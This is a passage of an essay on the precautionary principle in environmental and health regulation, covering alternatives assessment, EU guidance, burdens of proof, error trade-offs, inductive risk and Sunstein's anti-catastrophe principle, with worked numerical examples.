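Steel accepts the meta-principle on historical grounds. In a passage that Boyer quotes, Steel writes that there have been many long and costly delays in responding to environmental problems, while rushes into "unnecessary and seriously harmful" regulation are relatively rare. A rule that pushes policy towards earlier action would therefore correct an imbalance. This argument is better than a list of warnings that turned out to be right, because Steel also examines cases of excessive precaution and argues that they were few or did little harm.

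Munthe doubts that the record of past delays supports Steel's argument so strongly. It is uncertain whether governments that tried to follow the principle would have done better, so an argument that assumes they would have assumes its conclusion. He also thinks Steel needs an ethical theory to show that the delays were errors at all. This second objection seems too strong for a case like asbestos, since almost any ethical theory would condemn leaving thousands of workers to die when inexpensive ventilation could have saved many of them. The objection is more convincing where protection was expensive and the harm moderate, because people can then agree on what happened and still disagree about whether waiting was a mistake.

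Boyer objects to the scope of Steel's principle. The history Steel examines concerns public policy on health and the environment, and it supports a principle for catastrophes with a plausible mechanism. Yet Steel refuses to limit damage to catastrophes or to fix any standard of evidence. He also applies the principle to pre-emptive war and to a person deciding whether to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. Boyer suggests that other histories might justify some of these extensions. For example, a driver who knows he usually overestimates his skill has a reason to be more cautious than he judges necessary. For war, one would have to compare the attacks that governments failed to prevent with the wars they started over threats that turned out not to exist, and the comparison might well favour waiting.

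## Comparing alternatives and choosing the least burdensome

Steel's procedure can only choose among remedies that officials have already thought of. Supporters of an older proposal want regulators to start by searching for remedies. Regulators would ask whether there is a less dangerous way to get the same benefit, instead of how much harm is acceptable.

Mary O'Brien, a botanist who had worked for ten years on alternatives to toxic chemicals, argued for this approach in *Risk Assessment in the Northern Rockies* (1993). She complained that risk assessors work out how much damage to allow, rather than how little people need to do. One of her examples is a mill that used chlorine to whiten cardboard. Risk assessors might ask whether fish downstream could still reproduce. Under O'Brien's method, which she called alternatives assessment, officials would first ask whether cardboard needs to be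 so white.

Part of her objection is that assessors know too little. They may know what one chemical does to healthy laboratory rats, but people are exposed to mixtures, and there is generally no information on effects such as immune suppression. She also asks whether it is not premeditated murder to grant a permit on the estimate that one person in 100,000 will get cancer. That comparison would also condemn the safest way of making cardboard, since even that might kill someone. Her method needs only the weaker claim that a risk is harder to justify when people could avoid it. The bookseller Powell's similarly describes the premise of her later book as being that damage to health or the environment is unacceptable if there are "reasonable alternatives". Without the word "reasonable", the method would often favour making no cardboard at all.

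### Tickner's six steps

Joel Tickner, of the University of Massachusetts Lowell, turned the idea into a procedure for government agencies. His paper on "precautionary assessment" appears in the proceedings of a 2001 conference in Vienna, which Freytag, Jakl and colleagues edited as *The Role of Precaution in Chemicals Policy*. The procedure has six steps:

1. Problem scoping: officials define the problem broadly and list the plausible harms.
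2. Participant analysis: they decide who should take part, and at what stage.
3. Burden allocation: they decide who must supply information and take responsibility for preventing harm.
4. Environment and health impact analysis: they weigh the evidence about the hazard, people's exposure, the size of the possible harm and the uncertainty. They report the result as one of five categories, with a written explanation.
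5. Alternatives assessment: they ask what purpose the activity serves, collect many ways of serving it, compare these and select the best.
6. Precautionary action analysis: they choose a measure, which may be anything from further study to a ban, and plan how to monitor its effects.

Officials may repeat steps or take them out of order, and may shorten the fourth if they have strong evidence of a safer alternative. Tickner thinks the existence of an alternative is often reason enough to act on a mere suspicion of harm. In Manson's schema, by contrast, officials establish the damage and the evidence before they turn to the remedy.

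The formula for comparing a ban with an activity supports Tickner here. If an alternative provides the same benefit at the same price, people lose nothing when officials ban the original activity. Officials then only need to know that the alternative is less likely to cause the disaster.

Tickner's main evidence that this works is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, which requires firms to study how they use toxic chemicals and plan to use less. In the ten years after the Act, by his account, emissions of toxic chemicals fell by more than 80%, toxic waste by 57% and the use of toxic chemicals by 40%, adjusted for changes in production. The firms also saved more than $15 million. Without a comparison with other states, we cannot tell from these figures how much the firms would have cut anyway. But the savings suggest that some firms had cheaper and safer options they had never looked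 for.

### The least burdensome remedy in law

International law treated the choice of remedy as a question of cost. In the Bergen Declaration of 1990, European and North American ministers said that uncertainty should not delay "measures to prevent environmental degradation". Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which drew on that text two years later, added "cost-effective" before "measures". Strictly, a cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to achieve a given result, so the term only limits which measure a government should choose. But a government that takes it to mean "worth the money" can use it to reject every measure.

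The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives much fuller guidance. The Commission wanted to explain how it would use the principle and to stop governments from using it as disguised protectionism. It set these conditions on any precautionary measure:

- Proportionality: the measure should fit the level of protection that the government has chosen. Officials should consider less restrictive options that protect people equally well, and safer products. They should not aim at zero risk, although a ban is sometimes the only possible response.
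- Non-discrimination: officials should treat comparable situations alike, wherever a product comes from.
- Consistency: the measure should resemble those already taken in similar areas where the science is complete. (Steel uses the same word for a different requirement.)
- Costs and benefits: officials should examine the effects of acting and of not acting. This should include an economic analysis where feasible, but public health counts for more than economic considerations.
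- Review: the measure should last as long as the evidence is incomplete and the risk is too high to impose on society, and officials should revise it as the science develops.

These conditions govern the choice of means, as Steel's efficiency requirement does. The Commission treats the level of protection as a political decision, so a government that insists on a very high level can still justify a ban. The lawyer Wybe Douma, another contributor to the Vienna volume, thinks the proportionality condition looks like a test for the measure that restricts trade least. He warns against applying it strictly, because officials can calculate the costs of a precaution fairly easily but not its benefits. Holdway says in *Reducing Uncertainty* that the Commission's guidance still does not settle which actions officials should consider or how forcefully to apply them.

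Another problem with the wording on costs and benefits is that the Commission asks officials to compare the "most likely" consequences of acting and not acting. If a chemical has a 10% chance of causing thousands of cancers, the most likely consequence of not acting is that nothing happens. The Commission gives a better instruction elsewhere, telling officials to consider the potential consequences of inaction.

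Some European laws come closer to O'Brien's question. *Substitution* (Winter, 2018) describes the rule for the most worrying chemicals under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law. Officials may authorise such a chemical only if its benefits outweigh its risks and there is no suitable alternative. A company can therefore show that its chemical does more good than harm and still be refused authorisation. A cost-benefit analysis that included the alternative might reach the same result, but it would favour the old chemical if switching cost slightly more than the added safety was worth, whereas under REACH the alternative only has to be suitable.

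### Three remedies for a dry-cleaning solvent

Suppose that the solvent in a city's dry-cleaning shops has caused tumours in rats. The city wants to cut the staff's exposure by at least 80%, and its officials have three remedies to compare:

| Remedy | Cost per year | Exposure to the old solvent | Evidence about the remedy's own dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban dry cleaning | $12 million | None | Good: the shops close |
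| Limit exposure with sealed machines | $3 million | Down by 90% | Good: other cities have used them for years |
| Switch to a new solvent | $1 million | None | Poor: one short animal study, which found no harm |

The Commission's guidelines rule out the ban, because the exposure limit meets the target with less restriction. Choosing between the new solvent and the sealed machines is harder. Officials will pick the solvent if they treat a lack of evidence of harm as a sign of safety. If they require evidence that it is safe, they will pick the sealed machines, which cost $2 million a year more.

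Officials could also require the machines for now and test the new solvent. If the test costs $4 million and the solvent has an even chance of passing, the expected saving is $1 million a year, so the test pays for itself in four years. The saving is smaller if most of the $3 million goes on machines, because the shops cannot recover that money when officials revise the rule. Such sunk costs can make a legally provisional measure hard to reverse in practice.

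Now suppose someone suggests cleaning clothes with water and special detergents, for $4 million a year. Officials who followed the Commission would still choose the sealed machines, because the Commission looks for the least burdensome way to reach a given level of protection, and the machines meet the target for less. O'Brien looks for the least damaging way to get a given benefit, in this case clean clothes, and so would probably prefer water, which removes the last tenth of the exposure, unless the extra $1 million is unreasonable.

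### Adding an option

Suppose instead that the new solvent is safe to breathe but catches fire easily, and many of the shops are below apartments. The staff could get cancer from the old solvent, and a fire from the new one could harm the tenants. If these are the only options, a strong precautionary principle forbids both, and officials have to decide how many cancers are as bad as a fire. Cleaning with water avoids both dangers, so officials don't have to make that comparison if they include it among the options.

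Some of Sunstein's conflicts also depend on considering too few options. Zambia seemed to have to choose between genetically modified corn and hunger. Milling the corn before distribution would have kept farmers from planting it and spreading its genes to local maize, though it would not have addressed worries about eating it. Adding an option resolves a conflict only when the new option avoids both dangers and creates no serious danger of its own.

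### When the substitute is worse

Regrettable substitution is the replacement of one hazard with another that turns out to be as bad or worse. Refrigerants are a well-documented case. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. From about 1930, manufacturers replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are neither flammable nor very toxic. In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, and further research established that chlorine from CFCs was the cause. The ozone layer shields living things from ultraviolet light, so the switch to CFCs had created a risk to life worldwide.

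An alternatives assessment in 1930 would almost certainly have favoured CFCs, because nobody knew they could damage the ozone layer. But officials could have noticed that CFCs are extremely stable. Wilhelm Molterer, the Austrian minister who opened the Vienna conference, pointed out that persistent chemicals have caused harm in places their initial assessment did not cover. Officials could therefore count persistence against a substitute even when they cannot say what harm it might do.

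The switch away from CFCs caused another dispute. In *Implementing A Precautionary Approach in Decisions Affecting Health, Safety, and the Environment*, Ashford (2002) criticises the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, because it allowed the producers DuPont and ICI to promote their own substitute, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These also destroy ozone, and governments later agreed to phase them out too. Ashford thinks a stricter treaty would have led to better substitutes. He may be right, but the most common HCFC does only about a twentieth as much damage to ozone per kilogram as the main CFCs. If waiting for something better had kept CFCs in use for several more years, the ozone layer might have been worse off.

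Companies did not need to wait to give up some uses of CFCs. According to the European Environment Agency, Johnson & Johnson stopped using them in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before anyone discovered the ozone hole.

### Who draws up the list

Whoever chooses which alternatives to compare can often determine which one is selected. In *Can We Get “Alternatives Analysis Redux” Please*, Longueville explains that under American environmental law, an alternative is reasonable if it meets the project's stated purpose. A highway agency that states the purpose as "carrying more cars through the valley" has excluded a railway before the comparison begins. European developers need only describe the reasonable alternatives they have studied. A World Bank review of bank-financed projects found that the analysis of alternatives was often inadequate, partly because of when the key decisions were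 made. Many of the assessments considered only how to reduce the damage from a given design.

The usual reply is to let other people add to the list of alternatives. Tickner would have a diverse group ask what service the activity provides and then suggest options. The US National Academies' *Scoping, Problem Formulation, and Identifying Alternatives* recommends identifying the interested parties and settling the decision rules before looking for alternatives. Under REACH, third parties may submit information about alternatives, and a company that makes a safer solvent has a strong incentive to do so. But nobody earns much from pointing out that people could do without a product, so officials will probably have to add that option themselves.

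### Comparing without the missing numbers

Turner and Hartzell's doubt about "cost-effective" measures also applies to comparing alternatives. If nobody can estimate how dangerous one solvent is, it is unclear how anyone could compare it with four others. The chairs of the Vienna conference acknowledged that alternatives are often even less well documented than the substances they would replace.

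Ashford replies that a comparison does not need absolute figures, only a judgment that one technology is better or worse than another in each respect. This is enough when one option is better in every respect. But officials care about cost, performance, fire and pollution as well as health. If the rankings on these five criteria were unrelated and there were no ties, one of two options would be better on all five in only one comparison in 16. The rest of the time, officials have to weigh an advantage on one criterion against a disadvantage on another.

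Officials also need a rule for missing data. The Government of Canada's *Examining opportunities to support the transition to safer chemicals in Canada* calls for clear guidance on data gaps and a core set of properties that every assessment covers. Without these, officials may choose the least-studied chemical because it has no recorded harms. The participants in Vienna broadly agreed that companies should supply adequate data before they sell a chemical. Those data would help officials compare alternatives, although they would not have revealed the danger of CFCs in 1930.

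### When every option is dangerous

Alternatives assessment is least helpful when no option is safe, because a longer list of options gives officials more dangers to compare but no rule for comparing them. Ashford proposes trade-off analysis, in which an analyst sets out who would bear each cost and danger, and when, without converting everything into money. Elected officials then choose in public. He expects this process to rule out clearly unfair decisions but not to identify a single correct one.

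Another reply is that officials can add alternatives to the list. Tickner wants them to include technologies that are not yet fully developed, and to set goals that encourage companies to develop them. He mentions a proposal to reduce the amounts of potentially toxic substances in people's bodies by 5 to 10% a year, which would halve them in about 7 to 14 years. Officials could pursue that goal without knowing exactly what each mixture of chemicals does. But a gradual goal doesn't help with a decision that officials cannot revise, such as whether to release an engineered microbe that will spread by itself. If refusing is also dangerous, they still have to decide which danger is worse.

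## Precaution as a rule of argument, belief or procedure

If the precautionary principle is a rule about what officials should do, it may require and forbid the same measure when every option is dangerous. Some philosophers avoid this problem by reading it as a rule about which arguments people may use, what officials should believe, or how they should reach a decision. On these readings, something else has to determine what officials do.

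### Ruling out an argument

*Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes prescriptive versions of the principle, which tell people to act, from argumentative versions, which only restrict the arguments people may use. Its example of an argumentative version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which rules out only the argument "we are not certain that this is dangerous, so we should do nothing."

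The forbidden argument resembles the appeal to ignorance, the fallacy of treating a lack of proof that something is harmful as proof that it is harmless. *Taking action on developmental toxicity* accuses people who refuse to act against a toxin while the science is uncertain of this fallacy. That accusation is too broad, because someone may want to wait because she thinks a needless ban would be very costly, without believing that the toxin is safe. It is also reasonable to infer that a chemical is probably safe if researchers have looked for harm in several large studies and found none.

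An argumentative principle cannot contradict itself in the way Sunstein describes, because officials can reject bad arguments on both sides. In Zambia, for example, they could have rejected the argument that the possible dangers of modified corn should be ignored because nobody had proved them, and rejected the same argument about the danger of hunger. But they would still have had to decide whether to accept the corn. Sandin and colleagues call the philosophical interest of argumentative versions "rather limited" and spend the rest of their paper on prescriptive ones.

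### Beliefs that protect health

Martin Peterson later abandoned the principle as a decision rule. His argument in *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* (2007) relied on an impossibility theorem he had proved, although *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* rejects some of the theorem's premises. He proposed that the principle should instead guide the beliefs of doctors and other decision-makers. In his view, they should try to acquire beliefs that are likely to protect health, and it matters less whether those beliefs are likely to be true. He did not extend this advice to scientists.

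One of Peterson's examples concerns Swedish drug regulators, who in 1999 had to interpret an international study of a dangerous blood disorder. They decided to believe that its results did not apply to Swedes, perhaps because of some unknown genetic difference. Peterson says this belief entirely determined their decision about the drug.

A belief protects patients only through the actions it leads officials to take, so officials must know which action would protect patients before they can choose the belief. Suppose that withdrawing a painkiller would lead people to take another drug that causes internal bleeding. Believing that the painkiller is dangerous would then protect some patients and harm others, so "believe whatever protects health" could support believing either that it is dangerous or that it is not. This version of the epistemic reading therefore does not avoid the conflict.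 It is also hard to keep a belief after admitting that one adopted it because it was useful.

According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson also defends an "ecumenical principle", which requires decision-makers to consider all expert views. In 1906 this would have helped the French inspector who reported deaths in asbestos textile work. But it would also have required officials to listen to company doctors, and it includes no rule for how much weight each expert deserves.

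### False alarms and missed dangers

Another of Peterson's principles is to prefer false positives to false negatives. A false positive (type I error) is a false alarm, such as calling a harmless solvent harmful. A false negative (type II error) is a missed danger, such as calling a harmful solvent harmless.

Suppose that an agency tests 1,000 solvents on rats. In fact 100 of them cause cancer and 900 do not, but the agency does not know this. It calls a solvent harmful if the rats develop enough extra tumours, and it has to choose a cut-off. The results might be:

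| Cut-off | False positives, out of 900 harmless solvents | False negatives, out of 100 harmful solvents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 extra tumours | 9 | 50 |
| 5 extra tumours | 45 | 20 |
| 2 extra tumours | 180 | 5 |

Lowering the cut-off from 8 to 5 catches 30 more harmful solvents but adds 36 false alarms. Lowering it again to 2 catches another 15 and adds 135 false alarms. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the agency would need a better test, such as one with more rats.

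In ordinary science, researchers usually assume that a substance has no effect until they have strong evidence that it does. This keeps false positives rare but can leave a real danger undetected for a long time.

A preference for false positives is a reason to lower the cut-off, but it doesn't determine how far. To avoid every false negative, the agency would have to call all 1,000 solvents harmful. It therefore has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed danger. Lowering the cut-off from 5 to 2 adds 135 false alarms and avoids 15 missed dangers, so the lower cut-off is better only if a missed danger is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm (135 ÷ 15 = 9).

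### The argument from inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't keep moral values out of their judgments about evidence. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. This is called the argument from inductive risk. Juzaszek (2025), in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, repeats Rudner's example that we should demand much better evidence that a potentially lethal drug is safe than that a machine for stamping belt buckles works properly.

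Sandin and colleagues respond to critics who dismiss precaution as a value judgment. They agree that it is one, but point out that waiting for full scientific proof is a value judgment too. Scientists set their standards of proof largely to avoid wasting research effort, so the same standards are unlikely to always be right for protecting people.

Steel complains that defenders of precaution often repeat Rudner's argument without answering his critics. The critics' most common objection is that Rudner confuses accepting a hypothesis with acting on it. For example, a toxicologist could report a 20% chance that a solvent causes cancer and leave officials to decide what to do. That may be a good way to report results, but an agency has to either list the solvent as a carcinogen or not, and the listing has consequences. Rudner's argument therefore applies to the agency even if scientists can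 avoid it.

The standard the agency needs can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose that a missed danger is *m* times as bad as a false alarm, and that *p* is the probability that the solvent is harmful. Listing the solvent has the lower expected cost when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *m*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the agency should list the solvent when harm is more likely than not. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, a probability of harm above 10% is enough.

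### Does precaution distort belief?

John Harris and Søren Holm considered an epistemic version that gives more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who wanted pessimistic forecasts to count for more than optimistic ones. Harris and Holm objected that discounting evidence of safety would distort people's beliefs and could hold back science, doing more harm than good in the long run.

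They are right about that version. Suppose that a solvent is harmless, but each study has a 40% chance of wrongly suggesting harm. If the solvent were harmful, each study would have a 60% chance of suggesting harm. An alarming study should therefore multiply the odds of harm by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and a reassuring one should divide them by 1.5. After 100 independent studies, about 40 are alarming and 60 are reassuring. An official who started with even odds and counted every study once would have odds of 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1, that the solvent is safe. If she counted every alarming study twice, she would have odds of about 3,300 to 1 that it is harmful, and more research would make her more confident in that mistake.

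Requiring stronger evidence of safety does not have this effect; it only delays the right answer. Suppose she counts every study once, but treats the solvent as harmful until the odds of safety reach 100 to 1. She will typically need about 60 studies, because 36 reassuring results and 24 alarming ones give odds of 1.5^12, or about 130 to 1.

Juzaszek defends an epistemic principle of this second kind, in which the stakes affect how much evidence an institution needs but not what the evidence supports. Sandin and colleagues similarly say that a precautionary decision-maker gives each kind of evidence the same relative weight as anyone else, but needs less evidence before acting against a hazard.

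Stephen John argues in *How to take deontological concerns seriously in risk–cost–benefit analysis* (2007) that officials can keep using cost-benefit analysis, but should treat certain outcomes as specially bad and accept weaker evidence that a policy leads to them. His later paper *In Defence of Bad Science and Irrational Policies* considers the objection that precaution threatens "epistemic anarchy".

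John replies to the charge of distortion by arguing that regulatory science and ordinary science have different aims. Ordinary scientists want to know the truth, and later researchers build on what they accept, so one false positive can mislead people for years. Ordinary scientists can also wait for more evidence. Regulators mainly want to reduce risk, and they have to decide how to treat a substance in the meantime. In the 1990s, for example, British officials had to decide whether to accept that mad cow disease was linked to a fatal brain disease in people. They could reasonably have accepted the link for the purpose of protecting the public before biologists treated it as established.

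This is a good answer as long as people keep the two purposes apart. With a cut-off of 2 in the table above, the agency calls 275 solvents harmful, but 180 of them, about two-thirds, are harmless. The agency may be right to restrict all 275, but nobody should believe that each one causes cancer. If researchers cite the agency's list as a list of proven carcinogens, the distortion that worried Harris and Holm will enter ordinary science.

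### Assumptions to act on

A precautionary default, which is an assumption that officials use until they have better information, makes this separation explicit. The usual example is the factor of 100 that toxicologists put between animal and human doses. They commonly explain it as a factor of ten for differences between animals and people, multiplied by ten for differences among people.

If rats tolerate 50 milligrams of a solvent per kilogram of body weight, a regulator would by default divide by ten twice and set the human limit at 0.5. She can follow this default until there is better evidence without believing that 0.6 milligrams would hurt anyone. If researchers later show that people are no more sensitive than rats, she can drop one factor of ten and raise the limit to 5.

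Defaults don't contradict each other when officials apply them to several substances. An agency can divide the doses of a solvent and its substitute by 100 to set limits, then compare each limit with the amount workers breathe in. If workers would exceed both limits, the agency needs another way to choose between the two. A default can also be dangerous if people need the substance. The body needs some iron, although too much is poisonous, and dividing a tolerable dose by 100 would leave people with too little. Sunstein also accepts margins of safety, but someone still has to decide how large they should be and what they are worth.

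### Who has to prove what

The Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Harris and Holm object that nobody can prove a product will never cause harm, because the claim covers every future use of it. But a burden of proof need not require certainty. A legislature can specify how much evidence of safety is enough, just as it can specify how much evidence of danger a regulator needs.

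The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because it can then decide the outcome even if everyone agrees about the evidence. Suppose the law requires 95% confidence, and the evidence suggests a 30% chance that a solvent is harmful. If the agency has to prove harm, it will fail and the solvent will stay on sale. If the manufacturer has to prove safety, it will also fail, since 70% is less than 95%, and the solvent will come off the market.

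European law uses both arrangements. Juzaszek notes that the European Commission describes drugs, pesticides and food additives as products that often need approval before sale, so companies have to supply the evidence. For products that do not need approval, consumers or public authorities may have to show a risk.

Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much research gets done. A company that has to show that its product is safe has a reason to study it, while a company that can sell its product until someone else proves harm may prefer not to. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden. Anyone who wants to restrict a product would have to provide some evidence that it might cause serious or irreversible harm, and the company would have to provide information about the product. This would give companies a reason to do research without letting critics block a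 product on suspicion alone.

A burden of proof avoids contradiction only if the law specifies who loses when neither side can prove its case. If companies had to prove that a product was safe and regulators had to prove that banning it was safe, both could fail, and officials could neither permit the product nor ban it. The simplest way to break the tie is to favour existing practice and put the burden only on new products. That rule would have exempted white asbestos in 1912, because companies had by then been mining it in Canada for more than thirty years.

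### Striking out dangerous options

In 2003 Peterson proposed a procedural rule that comes closer to choosing an action. He called it a transformative decision rule because it turns one decision problem into another. Decision-makers remove every option that has a nonzero probability of an outcome worse than a fixed level *c*. They then need a different rule to choose among the remaining options.

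Suppose that a town has to deal with a leaking store of chemicals and sets *c* at −100. The engineers first estimate the worst outcome of each option and then revise their estimates after a closer look:

| Option | Worst outcome, first estimate | Worst outcome, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the store alone | −500 | −500 |
| Burn the chemicals on site | −400 | −400 |
| Take them away by truck | −80 | −300 |
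| Seal the store | −60 | −200 |

On the first estimates, the rule excludes both leaving the store alone and burning the chemicals. The town can choose either of the other two options, perhaps by comparing their costs. But the engineers then realise that a truck might crash beside a school and that the seal might fail and poison a reservoir. Now the rule excludes every option, although the town still has to do something about the leak.

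Strictly speaking, this is not a contradiction, because the rule never requires both keeping and removing the same option. In practice, though, an empty list is no more useful than a contradiction. The rule also empties the list easily, since a mere possibility of disaster is enough to trigger it, as with the catastrophe principle.

The town could ignore very unlikely outcomes, but small risks would then add up, as they do under other de minimis thresholds. It could also lower *c* gradually until an option survived. Sealing the store would survive first, when *c* reached −200. This procedure always selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it amounts to maximin. Peterson's rule would then choose an action, but with maximin's drawbacks.

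### Trivial or incomplete

Ahteensuu quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a legal principle gives a reason for a decision but does not require it. On this view, precautionary considerations can support opposite decisions without contradicting each other. In Zambia, officials with a low standard of evidence could have accepted both that modified corn might be harmful and that people might starve without it. The contradiction would return if another rule required them to act against every danger they accepted as possible.

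Whether a reading is trivial depends on what it requires people to give up, and the argumentative reading requires very little. Sandin and colleagues note that the European Chemical Industry Council adopted an argumentative version in 1999, after endorsing a prescriptive one in 1995. The council may have found it convenient to support a principle that never requires a restriction. The argumentative reading still has some force against officials who use uncertainty as an excuse, but Steel's meta-principle requires more.

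The epistemic and procedural readings are not trivial, because lowering the cut-off from 5 to 2 changes the agency's verdict on 150 solvents, and shifting the burden of proof can take a product off the market. Showing that these readings differ from cost-benefit analysis is harder. In a 2019 paper that Juzaszek quotes, John says officials should require more evidence when acting on a false alarm would have serious consequences, and less when missing a real danger would. A cost-benefit analyst who used the formula for *p* and *m* would agree.

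The difference is clearest when nobody can estimate *p*. The analyst needs that number, but an agency can still apply a default or refuse a licence because the company has not met its burden of proof. These rules are therefore useful for routine decisions about chemicals and drugs, where refusing or restricting one product usually leaves people with others. They help less when both refusing and approving could be disastrous. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* examines how to weigh the risks and benefits of changing genes that people pass on to their children, and it treats precaution as a rule of choice because that version is most relevant to the question.

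## Rules confined to catastrophe

Some writers, including Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, keep precaution as a rule about what to do but apply it only to catastrophes. His charge of incoherence holds only if a remedy's side effects are bad enough to trigger the principle again. Many remedies can cause serious harm, but far fewer can cause a catastrophe, so a principle limited to catastrophes will seldom forbid its own remedies. Sunstein (2005) remarks in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* that when the threat is human extinction, precautions are unlikely to carry an equally serious risk.

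The Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, cites offshore oil drilling as another case of unequal risks, because a country could avoid some drilling by saving energy.

Restricting the principle to catastrophes, like raising the minimum probability, avoids conflicts by making the principle apply to fewer threats. It would not apply to the dispute over arsenic in drinking water, for instance. But the restriction is not enough by itself. Manson's catastrophe principle covered only catastrophes and was still self-defeating, because the mere possibility of one could trigger it. Later versions therefore require the catastrophe to be realistic.

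### Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle

Sunstein proposed his own principle in that essay and in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. It applies when people face a catastrophic risk and nobody can assign a probability to it, a situation that economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight. Officials should then follow maximin and choose the option with the least bad worst case. If they can assign probabilities, they should use cost-benefit analysis.

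Most precautionary principles set only a minimum standard of evidence. This one also sets a maximum, because it stops applying once scientists can estimate the probability. Suppose a city bans storing a gas because nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophic explosion. If engineers later put the chance at one in a billion, the city may lift the ban, which seems right. If they put it at one in a hundred, a cost-benefit analysis will probably still support the ban.

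Sunstein limits the principle in four ways:

- Officials should consider all the risks, since it makes no sense to avert one catastrophe with measures that might cause another.
- They should choose the least costly means of averting it.
- They should avoid placing extreme burdens on the people least able to bear them. Poor countries, for example, should not have to pay much to solve a climate problem for which rich countries are mostly responsible.
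- They should take less precaution when it costs more.

Sunstein illustrates the limit on cost with two cases. If every nation could help eliminate the catastrophic dangers of global warming by paying $2 million, they should all pay. If eliminating the dangers would halve living standards worldwide, maximin still favors doing it, but he is not sure that this would be reasonable. He might require a demonstrable probability of catastrophe, "and a not-so-low one", before accepting that loss. In the meantime, he would take less costly steps and do more research.

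The $2 million payments would total about $400 million. Half of the world's output is now more than $50 trillion a year, over 100,000 times as much. Almost every climate policy that governments seriously consider costs between these amounts, and Sunstein gives no rule for how much to spend. His demand for a demonstrable probability is also odd, because the principle applies only when nobody can supply one. The best fix is probably to ask for stronger evidence as the cost rises, without insisting on a numerical probability.

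### Margins of safety

Sunstein's reconstruction of the precautionary principle combines the Anti-Catastrophe Principle with margins of safety for lesser risks that give some distinctive reason for concern. A review in the magazine America, however, describes the Anti-Catastrophe Principle as limiting regulatory precaution to potentially catastrophic pollution.

The arsenic rule shows how a margin might work. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the new limit would prevent about 25 deaths a year, and it valued a life at about $6.1 million. The deaths prevented would then be worth about $153 million, less than the $200 million cost. If officials added a margin of one third to the estimate, they would plan for about 33 deaths, and the benefit would roughly equal the cost. (This leaves out the non-fatal cancers, of which the agency expected to prevent about as many.)

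Officials should also apply a margin of safety to the rule's side effects, such as the illnesses from private wells. Margins on both sides don't contradict each other, just as toxicologists' defaults don't. But they change a cost-benefit analysis without replacing it.

### Irreversible harm and option value

Sunstein treats irreversible harm separately. The Rio Declaration mentions it, but he points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, including an hour spent playing tennis. People who invoke irreversibility mean something like a large and nearly permanent change to the environment. The change must also be for the worse. A minuscule permanent change in the world's temperature would not justify expensive precautions if it did little harm.

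In *Irreversibility* (2010), he distinguishes two reasons why it might matter. One is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open while one learns more. Suppose a government could log an old forest now for $10 million. There is a 30% chance that the forest contains a plant that would yield a drug worth $30 million, and botanists could find out within a year for $1 million. Preserving the forest for good is worth an expected $9 million, so if the government had to decide now, it should log. If it waits, it can keep the forest if the botanists find the plant and log it if they don't. In millions of dollars, waiting is worth

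0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 15,

which is $5 million more than logging at once. The advantage comes from the fact that the government can still log next year but cannot restore an old forest it has cut down. Officials don't need to know the exact chance of finding the plant, since waiting is better whenever that chance exceeds 5%.

The same argument can also support delaying spending. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but a country also can't easily recover what it has spent on new power plants. Option value favors early cuts in emissions only if the damage from emitting too much would be harder to undo than the waste from cutting too much. That is plausible if the damage could be catastrophic, but it still requires an argument.

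Sunstein's other reason is that some losses are qualitatively distinctive, or even unique. Option value doesn't explain why someone might regret the extinction of a species that would never have been useful and about which there was nothing more to learn. But many things are unique, including every hillside that a road crosses, so uniqueness alone isn't enough to determine how much a government should pay to protect something.

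### How Sunstein's view changed

In 2006 Sunstein developed these ideas as two principles. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* argues that when a harm is irreversible and officials know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for the option of preventing it later. The second principle calls for precautions against the worst cases whenever a catastrophe is possible. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives it three foundations: the distinction between risk and uncertainty, on which the 2005 version also relied; the fact that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss; and the concern that politicians may delay without justification when the costs come now and the benefits much later.

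These additions extend the principle to more cases, because people can make both mistakes even when they know the probabilities. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of losing a million lives is an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year, but a government might ignore it because the disaster will probably not happen before the next election. Calculating the expected loss correctly would fix that mistake, and doesn't require maximin. The 2006 principle is therefore closer to cost-benefit analysis than the original was.

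Sunstein returned to maximin in a 2020 article, calling it a terrible idea for regulation in general but possibly justified under Knightian uncertainty. He added that an uncertain technology may offer a "miracle", a huge benefit of small or unknown probability, which a regulator following maximin would ignore. In *Averting Catastrophe*, published in 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic, he argues that the rule "may be necessary" when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. He set almost the same conditions in 2005, with similar caution.

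### Gardiner's core principle

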